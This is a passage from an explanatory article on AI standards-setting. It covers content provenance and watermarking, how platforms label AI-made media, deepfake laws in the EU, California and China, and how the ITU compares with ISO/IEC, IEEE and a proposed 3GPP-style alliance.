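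Only five of the paper's 34 entries involve the ITU, and only one of those was finished, a 2018 framework for media services. The watermarking guide that Study Group 17 declined to approve in June 2026 was apparently X.ig-dw, so watermarking, the example Werner chose in 2024, still had no approved ITU guide two years later.

The ITU's largest contribution may be X.509, a certificate standard it developed long before deepfakes. C2PA's signatures rely on X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity. Werner can therefore fairly claim that ITU standards help people check a photograph, although the ITU's new work has contributed little to this so far.

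### Do the marks reach the viewer?

Platforms are the weakest part of the provenance system. In October 2025 The Washington Post took a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight major platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was AI-made, and viewers had to open the description to see this. In a larger test that autumn, the newsletter Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them.

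One video is a small sample, and platforms may have improved in the year since. But Google and Meta both sit on C2PA's steering committee, so ignorance of the standard can't explain the results. A platform gains little from telling its users that an entertaining video is fake, and it has to pay to build the label.

Watermarks survive careless editing better than deliberate attempts to remove them. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria tested a watermarking method called Stable Signature by cropping generated pictures to a tenth of their area. Their detector still identified more than 90% of them, with fewer than one false alarm per million pictures. That would be good enough for most ordinary sharing.

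In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a program that removes watermarks without information about how they work or access to the detector. They tested it on seven watermarking methods, and even with the most resistant one, the detector identified only 43% of the attacked pictures. A forger may not need to remove a watermark at all, since some image generators that anyone can download don't add one.

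All of this suggests that marks are more useful for proving what honest people made than for catching liars. According to ITU, Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, then C2PA's chair, used the phrase "affirmative authenticity" at the 2024 workshop. That is a more modest aim than combating deepfakes, and a more achievable one, because a newspaper can sign all its photographs even if forgers don't sign theirs.

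### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to require marks on AI-generated content, and some rely on standards to define which marks are acceptable. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output so that software can detect it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". The duty took effect in August 2026 for new systems, and the EU gave those already on the market until 2 December to comply.

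The act doesn't name C2PA or any other format. The European Commission left the details to a voluntary code of practice. The code's first draft, in December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single technique was sufficient. The ITU's workshop had reached the same conclusion 18 months earlier. Article 50 requires the companies that provide generators to mark their output, so it doesn't by itself stop a platform from deleting the mark.

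A California law passed in 2025 addresses that problem directly. From January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data and show users what they find. The law also restricts platforms from knowingly removing the data. It applies to data that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, so the statute doesn't have to specify a file format. Legislators writing such a rule need to know which specifications exist and who maintains them, which is probably the best argument for the ITU's joint work.

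Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the metadata, in a format set by a mandatory national standard. China therefore doesn't have to wait for companies to agree on a format, but a file that crosses a border may need different labels for different governments.

### Misinformation without deepfakes, and privacy

Even if every platform kept every provenance mark, most methods of misleading people would still work. At the summit where Werner made his remarks, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the non-profit Humane Intelligence, described networks of fake accounts that appear to support a view and gradually draw people into it. Identifying deepfakes, she said in UNOG Newsroom's *AI For Good Summit 2024* (2024), is "part of the solution" but not all of it. Fake accounts can support each other using only text, which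 leaves no image to check.

Misinformation can also use real pictures. Buttle and Parokkil list "false context", meaning accurate material with misleading information around it, as one type of misinformation, and call it low-tech but powerful. Provenance records can help a little, because the date in the record shows when an old flood picture is being presented as today's. But the signature will still be valid if a caption blames the flood on the wrong people.

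Somebody has to check the claim in these cases. TikTok told the ITU's 2025 workshop that it works with more than 20 fact-checking organisations, covering over 60 languages. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, warned in 2024 that analysing a single suspicious video takes a lot of time. He also said that people dismiss genuine footage as fake. Signed records may be most valuable against that tactic, because they give truthful witnesses evidence that they can show.

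Provenance records can also put a witness in danger. Someone who films soldiers beating a protester may want to prove that nobody edited the clip without revealing where they were standing or which phone they used. C2PA doesn't require a person's name in the record, and people can leave out sensitive details. Gregory argued at the workshop that how and in what context someone made a video may matter more than who made it.

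In the workshop's conclusions, ITU states that provenance records can preserve privacy, but also suggests that platforms could make it possible to identify people who post malicious content. Governments differ widely on what counts as malicious, and some would include the protest video. Leaving details out of the record protects the witness only as long as viewers, platforms and courts don't start treating an incomplete record as a reason for doubt.

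## Who else writes AI standards, and where does the ITU fit?

Most of the standards behind content provenance come from outside the ITU, as do the standards companies use to manage AI in general. The leading general standard comes from ISO and IEC, the ITU's partners in the deepfake work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes a well-known series on ethics. The ITU also has many AI documents, but most concern networks, multimedia and security.

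### Who votes

ISO and IEC give each country one vote, which a national standards body casts after consulting the country's companies, academics and officials. Since 2017 the two organisations have written their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs the committee's secretariat.

At the IEEE, people can vote on draft standards as individuals, and a Google employee's vote counts the same as an independent consultant's. Some IEEE projects let companies vote instead.

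| | ITU-T | ISO and IEC | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments, with companies and universities taking part | National standards bodies | Individual experts or companies |
| What approval takes | Consensus; one government can block a text that affects regulation | Two-thirds of participating countries in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 75% of ballots returned and 75% of votes in favour |
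| Main AI subjects | Networks, multimedia, security | Terminology, risk, data quality, management | Ethics, transparency, bias |
| Price | Free | About 200 Swiss francs for the main AI standard | Free for the ethics series |

An expert without backing from a government or large employer will find the IEEE easiest to join. A government that wants a veto has to work through the ITU. At ISO and IEC, countries have equal votes on the final draft, but a country with fifty experts will have written more of it than a country with one.

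### One standard from each

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. To comply, the maker of the skin cancer app must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks, and assess how the app could affect patients and society. It then compares its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justifies any controls it leaves out. It audits itself, and its managers review the results. An outside auditor can then certify the company, usually for three years with yearly checks.

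Certification is evidence that a company is well organized, but only indirect evidence that its app is good. The standard doesn't set a maximum gap in accuracy between skin types, so a certified company could offer an app that misses more cancers on darker skin, as long as the company had found the gap and dealt with it under its own criteria.

IEEE 7001, from 2021, covers the transparency of autonomous systems, including software that makes diagnoses. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires little more than clear written information with example scenarios. At level 3, a patient can ask a skin-cancer app why it flagged a mole and get a brief explanation. At level 4, the patient can also ask what the app would do in a different situation. A buyer can put a level in a contract and check whether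 the product reaches it. This makes IEEE 7001 much closer to a product test than 42001 is, although an app can explain its results well and still miss cancers.

The ITU's Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, describes how to fit machine learning into a telecoms network. Suppose an operator wants to switch off some mobile antennas at night to save electricity. Under Y.3172, base stations supply traffic data, which further components collect and clean. A model predicts demand, and a policy component applies the operator's limits, such as never switching off the antenna beside a hospital. Other components send the instruction to the equipment that carries it out. Y.3172 also includes a sandbox, where the operator can train and test the model before using it on the live network.

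The purpose is to let an operator use one company's model with another company's equipment. This might be very useful to an engineer at a phone company, but it wouldn't help a hospital manager or a regulator deciding whether an AI system treats people fairly.

### Which standards do people use?

Companies and regulators use ISO and IEC's standards for general AI governance more than the ITU's or the IEEE's. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for at least some of their services. China adopted 42001 as a national standard in 2024. The same year, Colorado passed an AI law, since delayed, that named 42001 as one of the frameworks a company could follow to show it was managing risk.

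The other framework the Colorado law named was the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is free and probably 42001's main competitor. It is voluntary guidance from one country's government, so it isn't an international standard, but many companies outside the United States use it.

European regulators have been less satisfied with ISO/IEC 42001. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that protects people's health, safety and rights, but 42001 lets an organisation start from its own objectives. The European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate standard for the act, though they can still borrow ISO and IEC's work on terminology and data quality. The new standard will carry more legal weight in Europe than any ITU Recommendation on AI.

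### How the bodies coordinate

The ITU, ISO and IEC formed the World Standards Cooperation in 2001 to avoid duplicating one another's work. Some of their standards share the same text. For example, the ITU's certificate standard X.509 is also ISO/IEC 9594-8. In a 2025 speech, *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, Lamanauskas said the three partners also wanted to bring human rights into technical standards and were working with the UN's human rights office to do so.

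The IEEE isn't a member, but it cooperates with the others. ISO and IEC have adopted IEEE 7000, the process standard that gave the ethics series its name, as a joint standard.

The three partners also hold the International AI Standards Summits, which began in New Delhi in October 2024. At the second, in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, they issued the Seoul Statement. They committed to considering AI's social effects and human rights as well as its engineering, involving more people, and helping build skills. These commitments are reasonable, and the one on human rights is fairly new for engineering bodies. But the statement sets no technical requirements for companies to meet.

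Their AI Standards Exchange Database is more practical, because someone drafting a standard can search it to see whether another committee has already done the work. It also includes documents from the IEEE and from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols. ITU's *Building the AI future for all* (2025) reports that the database held more than 700 standards when it opened in July 2025. By February 2026, Bogdan-Martin put the figure at over 850 "standards and technical publications", according to the Digital Watch transcript.

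The size of the database is a poor measure of how widely the documents are used, because each one counts once whether thousands of companies follow it or none do. The database accepts contributions from any AI standards group, so the total can also rise when a group submits old documents.

The ITU's count of its own work has a similar problem. In October 2024 it had published over 100 AI standards and was developing over 150 more, according to ITEdgeNews' *ITU advances work on latest UN calls for global AI standards*. In March 2025 Lamanauskas put the figures at 120 published and 130 in development, so the total was still around 250. By that November, ITU's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025) reported more than 470, published or in development. The study groups may have nearly doubled the total in eight months, the ITU may have changed what it counts, or both. Much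 of the work that document describes uses AI to manage networks, handle call signalling or run smart cities. Certificates, purchase contracts and references in laws would be better measures of influence, and 42001 is well ahead on those.

### Was the response quick?

Werner said in New Delhi that the ITU and its partners launched the summits within three weeks of the UN's Global Digital Compact, which nearly fits the dates. The UN adopted the compact on 22 September 2024, and the first summit, which ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) dates to 14–18 October, opened three weeks and a day later. The organisers could have announced it sooner. They had a large head start, however, because they held the summit during an ITU assembly that meets every four years and was already due in New Delhi.

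Werner then said that "we also launched" the database. Digital Watch's summary of the session puts both launches within the three weeks, but Werner didn't say that. The database opened on 11 July 2025, more than nine months after the compact. It was in development in October 2024, and the ITU was still building it in March 2025.

Y.3172 would have been a better example than the summit or the database because it is a standard. An ITU study group set up a focus group on machine learning in networks in November 2017, and the ITU approved Y.3172 about 19 months later, in June 2019. That is fast for a formal standards body, and the ITU's members knew the subject well.

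### What is the ITU supposed to do about AI?

Two resolutions define the ITU's work on AI, and both are narrower than Werner's case. *Resolution 214* (2022), from the ITU's top decision-making conference, tells the organisation to continue its work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies". It directs the ITU to help networks support AI and to use AI to make networks more efficient, but not to write AI standards. It mentions AI standards only in a list of work by other organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC.

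Resolution 101, which the ITU's standardization assembly adopted two years later, does cover standards. It instructs study groups to keep working on "applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), on subjects including network management, energy use, security and the Internet of Things.

The United States helped set these limits. Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) was one of the proposals behind Resolution 214. In 2024 the two countries and Australia proposed what became Resolution 101, and the assembly kept their title. The adopted text is a little looser than Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), which confined study groups to their "mandates and core competencies". The final version dropped "core competencies" and added trustworthiness and "assessment procedures".

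Some countries wanted the ITU to have a stronger role. An undated Asia-Pacific proposal, APT's *New Res (AI)*, called in its title for the ITU's standards work to "ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecoms and ICTs. Its lead contact was a Chinese delegate, assisted by delegates from India, Malaysia and Iran. Resolution 101 mentions trustworthiness but doesn't ask the ITU to ensure safety.

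Which AI systems an ITU study group can standardize depends largely on how broadly "ICTs" is defined. If the term means networks and the services that run on them, a study group can standardize AI for a base station but probably not a test for chatbots. If it means all information technology, almost any AI system qualifies.

The ITU's practice has moved toward the broad reading. In March 2025 it adopted Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Stokel-Walker reported that the recommendation's backers were turning it into a testing system they describe as global public infrastructure. The ITU's official language has also become broader. In a November 2025 document, the ITU interprets Resolution 101 as confirming its "recognized role in establishing trusted AI standards", leaving out the limit to telecoms and ICTs. ITU's *Report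 on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) has a pillar called "Standards and Policy".

### Should a UN agency do this work?

The ITU's strongest claim to a role in AI standards is its reach. Nearly every government can take part, and the ITU works with the UN's food agency on farming and with the WHO on health. In *Standards capture consensus on technologies for a better world*, Onoe promises that "All participants' voices are heard" and that they decide every step by consensus. Lamanauskas points to extreme imbalances between regions in AI patent ownership and in the skills to use the technology.

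This is a good argument for a forum like the ITU, but the ITU's advantage is smaller than its membership suggests, because most developing countries are missing from its detailed work. Most are also missing from SC 42, which has only a few dozen full voting members.

Critics worry most about government influence, particularly China's. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, and that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Stokel-Walker found that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to put F.748.44 into use, and that the ITU's new group on robots and other embodied AI has Chinese leaders. But a benchmark can be sound whoever proposes it, and China gained much of its influence by taking part. Taddei complained at the July summit that Western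 executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas his friends in China "have planned it".

Standards bodies also duplicate each other's work, and a company with one safety engineer can't follow the ITU, SC 42, the IEEE and the European committees at once. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE told the summit, "The fragments exist, but the middleware doesn't", meaning that nothing yet connects systems built in different jurisdictions. A database helps people find overlapping standards, but somebody still has to merge them or choose between them.

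The companies that build the leading AI models also develop shared protocols without the ITU. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way to connect AI models to outside tools, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about five months, with no vote at a formal standards body. A company can change such a protocol quickly because it doesn't need consensus among governments, but this also means that a government that dislikes a choice in the protocol has little say.

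### Washington, Beijing and the vote in Doha

On the day of Werner's panel in New Delhi, Kratsios told the same summit that the United States would "totally" reject global governance of AI, according to the AFP report in Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Technical standards aren't the same as governance, but the US government took a similar position at the ITU. Before the organisation's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, it proposed rewriting Resolution 214 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski.

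A ban on ethics work would go well beyond the limits the United States helped to write in 2022 and 2024. It would also directly conflict with Werner's argument that standards should include ethical requirements. Rutkowski, who opposed the change, called the other five proposals on the resolution modest. They came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Vietnam.

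China is much more supportive in public. Its industry minister, Li Lecheng, told the July summit that "AI for good" should be part of a standard's whole life, Stokel-Walker reported. South Korea hosted the second standards summit and, with France, backs the ITU's group on the identity of AI agents. The EU relies mainly on its own law and standards bodies, so it has less need for the ITU to govern AI.

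The Doha conference ended on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that 179 states attended and 158 signed the results. On AI, members agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*).

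The ITU therefore keeps its AI standards work. The published priorities tie that work to ICTs, much as the older resolutions did, and don't mention AI ethics, regulation or governance. Washington may have won part of what it wanted, or the press summary may simply have left those topics out. The ITU lets only authorised users read the provisional text, so the public can't yet check whether any part of the proposed ban survived. The Internet Society opposed a larger ITU role in internet addresses and network rules, but that dispute at the conference was separate from AI standards.

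### The 3GPP alternative

In another model, industry takes the lead. In November 2026 ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, signed a letter of intent with South Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC to explore a global alliance for AI specifications. According to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*, the alliance would draw on 3GPP, the partnership that develops standards for mobile networks. The letter allows only preliminary work, so the alliance does not exist yet.

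Standards bodies from several regions founded 3GPP in 1998 because separate mobile specifications were expensive and stopped phones from working abroad. Engineers from member companies write a single set of specifications, and each partner body then publishes it as its own standard. This process produced the specifications for 4G and 5G networks.

The ITU still has a role in mobile standards alongside 3GPP. For 5G, the ITU set performance targets, 3GPP wrote the detailed specifications, and the ITU checked them against the targets. Governments also coordinate radio spectrum through the ITU. A similar division of work for AI would fit Werner's account fairly well, because the ITU could collect requirements from hospitals and farmers while companies wrote the specifications.

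As with the ITU's telephone standards, the comparison works best for products that have to connect. AI agents from different companies need a common way to identify themselves and exchange requests, so their makers have a commercial reason to agree. An industry alliance has less reason to set a strict limit on how many cancers an app may miss.

The new group also lacks the American and Chinese standards bodies that belong to 3GPP. They haven't signed the letter, although companies from both countries can take part through ETSI. Developers in those two countries build most of the leading AI models, so an alliance without them would have trouble producing specifications that the rest of the world needs to follow.
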